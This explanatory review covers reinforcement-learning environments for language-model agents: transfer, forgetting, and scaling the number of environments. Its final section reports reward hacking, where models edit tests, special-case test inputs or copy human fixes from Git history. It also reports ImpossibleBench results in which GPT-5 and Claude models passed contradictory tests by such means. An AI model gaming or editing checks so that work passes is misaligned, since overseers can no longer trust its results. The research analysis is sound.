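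Sokoban might also have done less damage because the model learned less from it. Training raised the success rate by 36 points in Sokoban, compared with 61 in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by doubling the Sokoban training, which brought the rise to 68 points. The longer-trained model still did better in WebShop than the ALFWorld-trained one, at 36.9% to 30.5%. But in SciWorld it dropped to 9.7% and lost its lead. The results support the claim that a training environment needn't be realistic, but the evidence that Sokoban is better preparation for SciWorld is weak.

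Both measures are also crude. In Liu and colleagues' example Sokoban state, about half the text is instructions that don't change from step to step. The step count mainly reflects how often the model fails. If the model solved Sokoban at its starting rate of 14%, failed attempts would account for 43 of the average 44.0 steps, and successful attempts would average only about seven. With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking. Liu and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as indicative.

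### Adding irrelevant text

To test whether the correlation was causal, Liu and colleagues changed one of the two properties. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant sentences to what the model saw, but kept the goals, actions and rewards the same. In ALFWorld, these sentences described extra objects, such as a greasy jar near the sink. In WebShop, they were fake advertisements and trivial product details. The researchers suggest increasing the amount of added text until success in the training environment drops noticeably.

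The added text improved 11 of 15 results in other environments, lowered three, and left one unchanged. The average improvement was 2.8 percentage points. These are some of the larger changes:

| Start | Trained in | Tested in | Starting rate | Ordinary training | With added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sokoban | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 |
| A | ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 | 23.8 |
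| A | ALFWorld | Sokoban | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| B | WebShop | ALFWorld | 21.9 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| B | ALFWorld | SciWorld | 18.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

Only one of the 15 results, for training on WebShop and testing on ALFWorld, ended above the starting rate, so the method mostly reduced losses. It is still attractive because it requires few resources and lowered performance in the training environment by at most 4 points. The raw rates show the size of the effect better than the paper's percentage gains, several of which don't follow from its own formula.

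Liu and colleagues take this as proof that richer states cause better transfer. But the added text was random as well as long, so the benefit may come from variety. A model that sees different clutter each time can't rely on observations looking the same, and it gets practice at ignoring irrelevant text. Adding the same long paragraph every time would help separate the two explanations.

### Warm-up and reasoning

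A supervised warm-up also protected performance in the environments it covered. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the starting model without the warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the one with it. This didn't require demonstrations of success, because the warm-up's WebShop and ALFWorld data were the model's own attempts, with failures not filtered out.

The warm-up had the opposite effect in Sokoban, which it didn't cover. Models without the warm-up stayed slightly above their starting rate after training in ALFWorld or WebShop, while models with it fell from 14.1% to 9.8% and 9.0%, respectively. Liu and colleagues conclude that a warm-up consolidates the abilities it includes and makes others more likely to be lost. But its protective effect may look larger than it is, because start A had learned WebShop in just 20 updates, and a skill learned so recently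 may be unusually easy to lose.

Writing out reasoning before each action had an even larger effect in some cases. The models normally did this, but Liu and colleagues also trained and tested models that gave only the action. After ALFWorld training from start B, WebShop success was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without. Removing reasoning lowered at least 13 of the 18 results in other environments, but it often did no harm in the training environment. From start A, the model without reasoning gained 51 points in ALFWorld itself, compared with 47 for the model with reasoning.

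Their explanation is that a model can learn shallow patterns that work in one environment, such as always opening the fridge for certain requests, and that writing out its reasoning makes it rely on them less. However, they turned reasoning off in both training and testing. An untrained model might also do worse in WebShop without reasoning, so part of the difference may come from testing without reasoning rather than from what the model learned.

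### Why one study found gains and the other losses

The choice of environments can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Transfer | Xi, Qwen 3B | Xi, Qwen 7B | Liu, start A | Liu, start B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld to WebShop | +6.6 | +5.7 | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop to ALFWorld | +9.9 | −2.4 | −15.0 | −4.9 |

The starting models probably explain much of the difference. Xi and colleagues began with models that had no special training in any of the five environments. Liu and colleagues first gave theirs some WebShop skill, so the 34.4% was a recent gain that later training could undo. The original Llama model almost never succeeded in WebShop, so 15.2% would look like an improvement over it.

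The interfaces may also affect how far training carries over. All four of Liu and colleagues' environments list the valid actions and use the same format for replies. Among Xi and colleagues' environments, only BabyAI lists the valid actions. If an untrained model fails partly because it hasn't mastered giving valid actions over many turns, practice in any environment can help it in the others. A model that already has a list to choose from and some training in the format has less room to improve in this way.

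The studies also differ in model family and scoring. Xi and colleagues' version of WebShop can give partial credit, while Liu and colleagues count only full successes. Running the untouched Llama model through Xi and colleagues' experiment would show how much the starting point matters. Until someone does, neither the small gains nor the losses are a safe general estimate. In both studies, training in one environment improves performance in that environment far more than in any other.

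### One environment after another

Developers may want to add an environment after a model has trained in others. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. After the second round of training, scores in the first environment fell by about 2 points on average. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA.

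Training in one environment first didn't usually raise a model's final score in a second, although it may have helped the model learn faster. Compared with training in the second environment alone, the final score was higher in only 5 of the 20 pairs, and on average it was 2.3 points lower. In the worst case, a model that trained in ALFWorld first reached 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for a model that trained only in BabyAI. These results are less favourable than the paper's statement that the final score is generally as high or higher.

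The order of training can greatly affect how well the model does in environments it hasn't seen. After training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, the model scored 40.6 in TextCraft. In the reverse order it scored 25.0, below the untrained model's 33.6, even though training in either environment alone had slightly improved the score. Xi and colleagues think the first order works better because it moves from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one.

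Finally, they trained a model in all five environments in sequence and compared it with *joint training*, in which tasks from all five are mixed at random. The results were similar, which is useful to a developer who wants to add an environment without repeating all the earlier training. The order of the environments made little difference to the final scores, although they tried only a few orders. Over the long sequences, there was more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA than in the other environments. The comparison doesn't show which method prepares a model better for a new environment, because the models were trained in all five test environments.

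### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

A loss of 2 points is small, since neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, the older abilities stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but declined with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

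Their explanation uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the same measure of distance that appears as a penalty in GRPO. For two probability distributions p and q over possible outputs y, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it becomes large when q gives little probability to outputs that are common under p. Swapping p and q generally changes the value.

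Suppose a question has two correct answers. Before training, the model gives answer A 30% of the time, answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model ends at 75% A and 25% B. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always writes B, it ends at 100% B. Both trained models are always right, but the KL divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.92 nats after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

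This happens because the training is *on-policy*, which means that the model learns from its own attempts. Such training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally, whereas a teacher's solution may be something the model would almost never write. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing four methods. The two that used the model's own answers preserved old abilities well, including one that trained only on correct answers. The two that used outside answers caused more forgetting, including one that also trained on wrong answers. Learning from mistakes, which other researchers had proposed as the explanation, therefore wasn't the deciding factor.

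Shenfeld and colleagues also found that how far a model diverges from the original, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites only the higher figure. In the image experiment, how much the weights changed was a much poorer predictor. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparse weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues observed to rounding in a low-precision number format. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same, so sparse changes can't explain why models keep old abilities.

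Imitation needn't cause much forgetting if the examples are close to what the model already does. In the image experiment, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the original model's own preserved more of its earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues' warm-up, in which the model imitated attempts like its own, protected performance on WebShop and ALFWorld.

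*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model with one old behaviour and one new one. Training only on examples of the new behaviour drives the probability of the old one to zero. An objective that resembles reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty can preserve the old behaviour, but only if the target includes it. Even then, once the old behaviour becomes rare, a batch of the model's own attempts may contain no examples of it, so training can no longer maintain it. Mixing in some examples of the old behaviour solves this problem.

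Later experiments show that on-policy training reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets, which the model was less likely to have seen before. The table compares average accuracy measured right after training on each task with average accuracy at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the paper's own method.

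| Method | Just after training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO's loss of nearly 11 points was about half that of supervised fine-tuning, but still large. On navigation, the GRPO-trained model ended at 15.3%, below the 20.8% it scored before any training.

Luo and colleagues argue that GRPO's usual divergence penalty is measured on the wrong task, because it limits how much the model's outputs change on the current task, while forgetting comes from changes in its outputs on earlier ones. The two changes are similar only when the tasks are similar. Across three model sizes, adding this penalty slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting. CPO instead penalizes further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, which doesn't require keeping data from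 those tasks.

A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also suggests that how much a model forgets doesn't depend only on how far training moves it. Two training methods moved a model almost equally far, but it kept 95% of its earlier performance with one and 83% with the other. The experiment measured distance differently from Shenfeld and colleagues, so it doesn't directly test their result.

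A model may also retain an older skill better if it has learned that skill thoroughly. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, a model trained in WebShop until it stopped improving kept nearly all of that skill through later ALFWorld training, with its score falling from 86.5 to 86.0. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a model with only 20 updates of WebShop practice lost more than half of its success rate. Both experiments used on-policy training with GRPO, but their models and scoring also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives developers a reason to test half-learned skills especially carefully when they add a new environment.

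## What changes when the number of environments grows

Training a model in one environment mainly improves its performance in that environment. Developers who train in hundreds or thousands of environments hope the model will also learn skills that work in environments it has never seen.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, studied the idea in game-playing agents. It introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents trained on few levels did well on those and much worse on new ones. The gap shrank as the number of training levels grew, but in some games closing it took as many as 10,000 levels. Each agent trained and tested in a single game, where the controls and physics stayed the same, so new levels were new tasks in a familiar environment. Developers of language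 models, however, need to know whether training in more environments helps a model in one it has never seen.

### From one puzzle to 256

Zeng and colleagues tested this with their puzzle suite. They set aside 50 of the 400 puzzles and built four training collections of increasing size from the rest, each including every puzzle in the one before it.

| Puzzles in collection | What the collection adds |
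|---|---|
| 1 | multiplication |
| 4 | division, sorting, and a game named after Euclid |
| 16 | 12 more, including Hamiltonian paths, shortest paths and logical satisfiability |
| 256 | 240 more |

They trained four models on each collection: Qwen2.5-7B-Base and three 1.5-billion-parameter models that had already had some reasoning training. The test had 2,500 problems, 50 from each held-out puzzle, at difficulty levels 0 to 4, and the models had one attempt at each problem. All four models became more accurate on the held-out puzzles with every larger collection.

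A run of 400 updates uses 51,200 tasks, regardless of the collection's size. With the smallest collection, all of them are multiplication problems, while the largest collection gives each puzzle about 200. Training a little on each of many puzzles improved performance on unseen puzzles more than training heavily on a few. An earlier project, InternBootcamp, had also found that adding environments helps, but according to Zeng and colleagues, its tests didn't guarantee that the puzzles were new to the model.

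The collections differ in more than size, though. The two smallest are mostly arithmetic, which may be poor preparation for the many test puzzles that involve graphs, games or counting arrangements. There was also only one collection of each size, and the choice of environment can matter a great deal. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, training in SearchQA greatly improved the larger model's WebShop score, while training in BabyAI greatly lowered it. Testing several random collections of each size would help separate the effect of the number of puzzles from the effect of which puzzles were included.

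### Broader skills or closer relatives

A larger collection of environments could help with held-out puzzles because the model learns something general, such as keeping careful track of intermediate results. But it could also help because it is more likely to contain a puzzle very similar to the one in the test.

If one puzzle in a hundred is a close relative of a given test puzzle, the chance that a random collection of n puzzles contains at least one relative is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4% for 4 puzzles, 15% for 16, and 92% for 256. Average accuracy on the held-out puzzles would therefore rise as the collection grew, even if training helped only with close relatives.

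The puzzle lists that Zeng and colleagues published contain several pairs that look closely related:

| Held-out puzzle | Puzzle in the collection of 256 |
|---|---|
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |
| MinimumSpanningTree | MinimumSpanningTreeCounting |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| StoneIntervalsGame | StoneGame |
| SubgraphIsomorphism | GraphIsomorphism |

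None of the puzzles in the right-hand column is in the collection of 16. Puzzles with similar names may still need different methods, and other held-out puzzles, such as CowDanceShow, have no obvious counterpart in training. A researcher could compare, without new training runs, the gains on held-out puzzles that have a counterpart with the gains on those that don't.

If models learn general skills from their training environments, a large enough collection should prepare them for jobs that nobody has simulated. If they improve only on tasks that closely resemble those environments, someone has to build an environment similar to each job.

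### Puzzles and outside benchmarks

Tests from outside the suite are less exposed to this problem. Zeng and colleagues trained the second version of the ProRL model on all 400 puzzles and tested it on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Its average score rose by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours, whereas continuing to train on its old problem set for 3,600 hours had raised it by 0.49 points. The researchers hadn't designed the puzzles to resemble these benchmarks, so some of what the model learned evidently applied well beyond the puzzles.

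This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the number of environments, because there was no run with 16 or 100 puzzles. Any new material might have helped a model that had stopped improving. The plateau may also have come partly from the training method, since *BroRL* got a ProRL model to improve further by sampling more attempts per task.

A second experiment started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model that had learned to reason by imitation and had no earlier reinforcement learning for reasoning. Zeng and colleagues trained one copy on the 400 puzzles and another on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, with the same settings and number of updates. The puzzle-trained model scored about 2 points higher on average. Programming and logic tests naturally favour training on puzzles over training on mathematics problems, but the puzzle-trained model also did better on two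 of the mathematics benchmarks, OMEGA-500 and OlympiadBench, and about equally well on the AIME. For this one small model, the puzzles were at least as useful for competition mathematics as the mathematics problems were.

### Four kinds of problem instead of one

Another way to isolate the effect of variety is to keep the number of problems fixed. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, trained Qwen3-8B Base on 20,000 problems from one environment, then repeated the training with 5,000 problems from each of four. A language model wrote all the problems, which involve short programs:

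- *Induction*: write a function that fits a description and some example inputs and outputs.
- *Deduction*: predict what a given function will return for a given input.
- *Abduction*: find an input that makes a given function return a given output.
- *Fuzzing*: find a valid input that makes a test of the function fail.

The single-environment run used only induction, the closest of the four to an ordinary programming problem. The model trained on the mixture did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks, although none of the training problems was about mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it was slightly behind with one attempt per problem and ahead with ten. Training on induction alone also made the model better at easy programming problems but worse at medium ones, which didn't happen with the mixture.

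The LiveCodeBench result fits the earlier evidence that training makes a model's attempts more alike. Training on several kinds of problem may slow this loss of variety, which would help more when the model has ten attempts than when it has one.

More problems of the same kind helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues trained the same model on real programming-contest problems, scores levelled off early whether it had 25,000 problems or 81,000. With the same amount of training, adding 20,000 synthetic induction problems to the smaller set gave better results on most LiveCodeBench measures than using the larger set. Llama-3.1-8B also scored higher on mathematics, and on LiveCodeBench with ten attempts, after training on 20,000 problems from the four synthetic environments than after training on 25,000 real ones.

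The improvement in mathematics may come from the particular environments added rather than from their variety. Deduction and abduction require a model to trace a program step by step, which is closer to solving a mathematics problem than writing a program is. When Qwen3-8B trained on real problems plus synthetic induction problems, its mathematics scores stayed about the same or fell slightly, so adding one environment of a familiar kind wasn't enough. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest that different environments help different skills. If training on 20,000 deduction problems alone produced the same gain in mathematics, variety would explain little of it.

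A mixture of four environments may also do well because it contains a better range of difficulty. In another of their experiments, training on medium problems gave the best balance between fast learning and performance on new problems, while easy problems led to overfitting and hard ones were rarely solved.

### Applications with tools

The puzzles and programming problems all end with one answer, but Wang and colleagues studied interactive environments. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10, 100 or 526 of their generated applications. Its performance on outside benchmarks got much worse with 10 applications, which they attribute to overfitting. It improved substantially with 100 and further with 526.

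In this experiment, the number of tasks grew along with the number of applications. The full training set had 3,315 tasks, or about six per application, so ten applications would have had about 63. A run of 96 updates with 64 tasks each draws 6,144 tasks. If the smallest run followed that schedule, the model saw each task almost a hundred times, compared with about twice in the largest run. The poor result with ten applications may therefore reflect too few tasks as much as too few environments. Training on ten applications with 330 tasks each would help separate the two effects, because the total number of tasks would be about the same as in the full set.

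For their main results, Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of model on the 526 applications and tested them on three benchmarks that the applications weren't built for. MCP-Universe, the only one not mentioned above, has tasks that use real services such as maps, financial data and web search. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

| Model | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
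|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.2 → 6.7 |
| 8B | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14B | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, which is encouraging given that a language model wrote the environments from little more than a list of website names. The gains on MCP-Universe are small in absolute terms. Its percentages are consistent with a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest model went from solving 11 tasks to 12, and the 8-billion-parameter model from 12 to about 20.

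The BFCL gains are larger, but most of them come from single-turn tasks, even though the applications were meant to train models for long tasks. The overall score is the average of two single-turn categories and one multi-turn category. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the single-turn scores rose from 59.6% to 80.4% and from 58.0% to 72.4%, while the multi-turn score rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%. The multi-turn category contributed about 0.4 points of the 12.1-point overall gain. A breakdown by difficulty shows a similar pattern.

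| Tasks | BFCL before | BFCL after | τ²-bench before | τ²-bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 53.6 | 80.3 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| Medium | 60.0 | 75.3 | 22.7 | 28.8 |
| Hard | 43.9 | 45.0 | 20.5 | 25.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that performance on hard tasks depends on abilities the model already had. That seems right for BFCL, but on τ²-bench, scores on the hard tasks rose by 4.5 points, about half the gain on the simple ones.

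### Learning the interface

Part of the BFCL gain may come from learning the test's method of calling tools. In training, the models reached everything else through two commands, `list_tools` and `call_tool`, and Wang and colleagues adapted the benchmarks to use the same two. The untrained model had no practice with this arrangement, which could explain why it did worse on simple BFCL tasks than on medium ones.

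The results for EnvScaler, the rival collection of 191 environments, look similar. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it scored only 33.7% and 31.8% in the two single-turn categories, but 45.0% in the multi-turn category, the same as the model trained by Wang and colleagues. Its low single-turn scores are more likely due to an unfamiliar interface than to an inability to make a single call, since it handles long tasks as well as their model does.

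There is some evidence against this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter model's BFCL score fell slightly, to 52.5%, when it trained in applications that GPT-5 simulated. If it practised with the same two commands there, learning the interface can't account for the whole gain. But training in simulated applications raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 67.7%, a gain about 70% as large as the one from coded applications. Testing all the models in each benchmark's original format would give a better estimate of how much tool use improved.

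The comparison with EnvScaler also shows that a larger collection isn't always better. On τ²-bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% after training on EnvScaler's 191 environments and 33.5% after training on 526 of Wang and colleagues' applications. EnvScaler's training included imitation as well as reinforcement learning, and its environments were built from existing task sets that Wang and colleagues suspect overlap with τ²-bench. On the other two benchmarks, training on EnvScaler lowered the model's scores and produced worse results than training on Wang and colleagues' applications.

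### Equal numbers and unequal gains

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a much larger collection of 4,000 simulated environments. The environments imitate OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform used for tasks such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. The Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter model in them and tested it on two benchmarks of such tasks. The team also tried replacing its specially trained simulator with a general model, Qwen3.6-Plus.

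| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

With the general model as simulator, training brought almost no improvement. Thousands of environments are apparently of little use if they don't respond realistically.

The count of 4,000 environments may also be too high. The Qwen Team started from a small pool of real sessions and varied the files, accounts and requests while keeping the structure of each workflow. Under the strict definition, much of this is new tasks in the same environments. Both benchmarks test the kind of work the model had practised, so the gains show that skills learned in a simulation carry over to real software of the same kind, but not that the model became better at other kinds of work.

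The content of the environments made a large difference in two further experiments. Ordinary training in simulated tool services lowered the model's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the Qwen Team had the simulator add difficulties, such as occasional errors and incomplete results, the score rose to 36.1%. On MCPMark, another tool benchmark, the score rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without the added difficulties and to 33.8% with them.

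To target a particular weakness in web search, researchers built 1,000 fictional worlds in which the search results hinted at answers without giving them in full. A model trained in these worlds learned to open more pages, rising from 2.5 per attempt to 4.0, while a model trained with a real search engine fell from 2.5 to 1.5. Within the first 60 updates, the model trained in fictional worlds reached 50.3% on WideSearch, a benchmark of real-world information gathering, compared with 45.6% for the one trained on real search.

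This experiment also included a large model, with 397 billion parameters, which improved by 3.9 points on WideSearch, from 70.1% to 74.0%. The 35-billion-parameter model improved by 16.3 points, from 34.0% to 50.3%. The larger model had less room to improve, but even as a share of the points it could still gain, its improvement was only about half as large. Most experiments on the number of environments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and we can't assume that models that already do well would gain as much.

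### Does breadth lead to general ability?

Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need many environments with different rules, and that more tasks under the same rules can't take their place. Let V(E) be the average result an agent achieves in environment E after a fixed number of steps in which to adapt to it. Training on more tasks in one environment E₀ aims to raise V(E₀). Training across environments aims to raise

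$$J_{\text{env}}=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim p(E)}\big[V(E)\big]$$

where p(E) is the distribution from which the developer draws environments. They measure the mismatch between the two aims as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{E\sim p(E)}\big[\,|V(E)-V(E_0)|\,\big]$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time in the calendar it trained in, 40% in a different calendar, and 20% in an expense system, and all three are equally likely. The mismatch is the average absolute difference from the training success rate, or (0 + 50 + 70)/3 = 40 points. Using absolute differences keeps environments where the agent does unusually well from cancelling out those where it does badly. Training on more tasks in the first calendar might raise the 90% to 95% without improving the other two rates.

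The argument is correct, but J_env is an average over the environments that a developer can generate. If they all consist of records to find and edit, an agent can have an excellent average and still fail in software that works differently. The argument also concerns the training objective, and the paper has no experiment to show how far the results extend beyond p(E). Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report how their environments vary in actions, behaviour, observations and feedback, and test an agent by changing one of these at a time, which would be much more informative than a count of environments.

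Zhang and colleagues discuss the objection that the quality of environments matters more than their number. They agree that careful design by experts is often the fastest way to get a good environment, and see automatic generation as a way to add controlled variations with little effort. The difference between the two simulators in the OpenClaw experiment supports the objection. For a company whose product runs in a single system, Zhang and colleagues suggest generating variants of that system with different layouts and contents, which doesn't require a wide range of environments.

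People disagree about how much models can gain from training on more environments. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, predicted in 2025 that training on thousands of them would give models broad ability. The company has a commercial interest in being right. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the effort developers put into building environments suggests models generalize poorly, because models that generalized well would not need skills built in one by one.

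Both views are compatible with scores that rise as a collection grows. They disagree about jobs unlike any in the collection, and held-out puzzles from the same suite are a poor test of that. Training on puzzles and programming problems also improved scores on outside mathematics benchmarks, which is better evidence for Mechanize's view, although the average gains from the puzzles were only 2 to 3 points. The hard BFCL tasks, where 526 applications added about one point, give Patel's view some support. But his inference is weaker than it looks, because a company might build an environment for a particular job even if its models generalized well. A few extra points in a paid product could easily justify the cost.

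None of the experiments compares different numbers of environments at the scale Mechanize had in mind. The largest comparisons stop at 256 puzzles and 526 applications. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on, say, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 environments, with the same total number of tasks, and test them in a domain absent from training. If performance in that domain kept rising as the number of environments grew, Mechanize's prediction would look much stronger.

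*LLM-in-Sandbox* (2026) suggests that a single general computer environment may substitute for many specialized ones. A model with a command line, files and network access can edit spreadsheets, search for information and write programs using the same few kinds of action. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a developer could get a lot of variety by adding tasks to one environment. A shared computer removes many differences between interfaces, but the software on it still has its own rules. If a calendar requires a manager's approval for every change, the model has to learn that rule whether it uses a special tool or types a command.

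## How flawed environments reward shortcuts

Each added environment brings another verifier, which may reward work the model hasn't done. A *shortcut* is behaviour that earns reward without the skill or result the environment's designers intended. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the test lists and prints the expected answers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely regardless of how they earned their score, so a shortcut that first appears by accident can become routine.

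### From accident to routine

Suppose a shortcut turns up once in 1,000 attempts, and a batch contains 500 tasks with eight attempts each. The chance that at least one of the 4,000 attempts uses it is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{4000}\approx 0.98$$

If the shortcut works in only a tenth of the tasks, the chance that it appears at least once is 33% in one batch and 98% over ten. Even a shortcut that appears once in 100,000 attempts on average would turn up about eight times in each of Zeng and colleagues' runs, which had 400 updates with 2,048 attempts per update.

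How strongly the update reinforces the shortcut depends on the other attempts in the group. If the other seven fail, GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of about +2.65, as it did for the lone success in the calendar example. If four of the others succeed honestly, the shortcut and the honest solutions each get only +0.77. Training therefore reinforces shortcuts most strongly on tasks that the model can't yet do.

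The worst case is a task with a shortcut but no honest solution, because a group of attempts then changes the weights only if at least one of them used the shortcut. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments where models can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour in the company's Claude models.

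The process also feeds itself, because a more common shortcut appears in more groups:

| Share of attempts that use the shortcut | Groups with at least one use, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 39 |
| 10% | 285 |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the shortcut works in every task. The growth stops once nearly all attempts succeed in the same way, but by then the model uses the shortcut almost every time.

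### Faulty checks, leaked answers and mistaken goals

*Reward hacking* is a shortcut that exploits a fault in how the environment computes the reward, so a better verifier can stop it. In coding environments, a model can edit the tests, recognise their inputs, or end the program early with a success signal.

A better verifier doesn't help when the environment contains the answer. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that when a developer restores a repository to the version before a bug fix, the later versions remain in Git, the software that stores its history. A model that knows where to look may find the human fix there. If the model copies it, the tests pass because the fix is correct, so the developer has to remove the later versions instead of improving the tests. Gui calls this copying reward hacking too.

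A model can also learn the wrong goal when both the reward and the environment are sound. The standard example is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies, and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still moved through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, which had earned the same reward as reaching the coin during training.

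A success rate can hide this kind of mistake. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the standard agent probably got most of its coins by accident on its way to the end. *CoinRun* suggests that the remaining difference may come from the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Language models' apparent dependence on BabyAI's list of valid actions may be a similar case, since the list was always there in training.

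### How often test suites are wrong

Even carefully checked collections contain many faulty tests. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 bug reports from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

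In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, one problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Another 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

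The rate for the whole benchmark is lower, because the auditors chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. That is still a lot, given that three experts had approved each problem, and a developer with tens of thousands of training tasks can rarely review them as thoroughly.

The auditors mostly found tests that reject correct work. These tests encourage shortcuts too, even though reward hacking relies on tests that accept incorrect work. When strict tests reject most honest solutions, the reward goes to whatever passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. If a developer trained on such tasks, the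 model would earn more reward for remembering or finding the official fix than for working out a different one that was equally good.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

It is usually hard to tell from a score whether a model cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, so a model that passes must have violated it. A *one-off* change alters one expected value, so that a test requires, for example, 3 when the correct answer is 2. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. The model is instructed to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if it finds a flawed test.

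Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. Zhong and colleagues checked the tasks based on SWE-bench Verified by running the new tests on the original human fix and on the unchanged code. They discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because the fix or the unchanged code passed, which left 349 tasks of each type. They couldn't run this check on the 103 tasks based on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

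The models could read and edit the tests, and they got feedback after each failed submission. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The LiveCodeBench tasks involve a single file, and the models attempted them without tools. OpenAI's models used several methods on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, including treating the tests' inputs as special cases and changing how the program compares values. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

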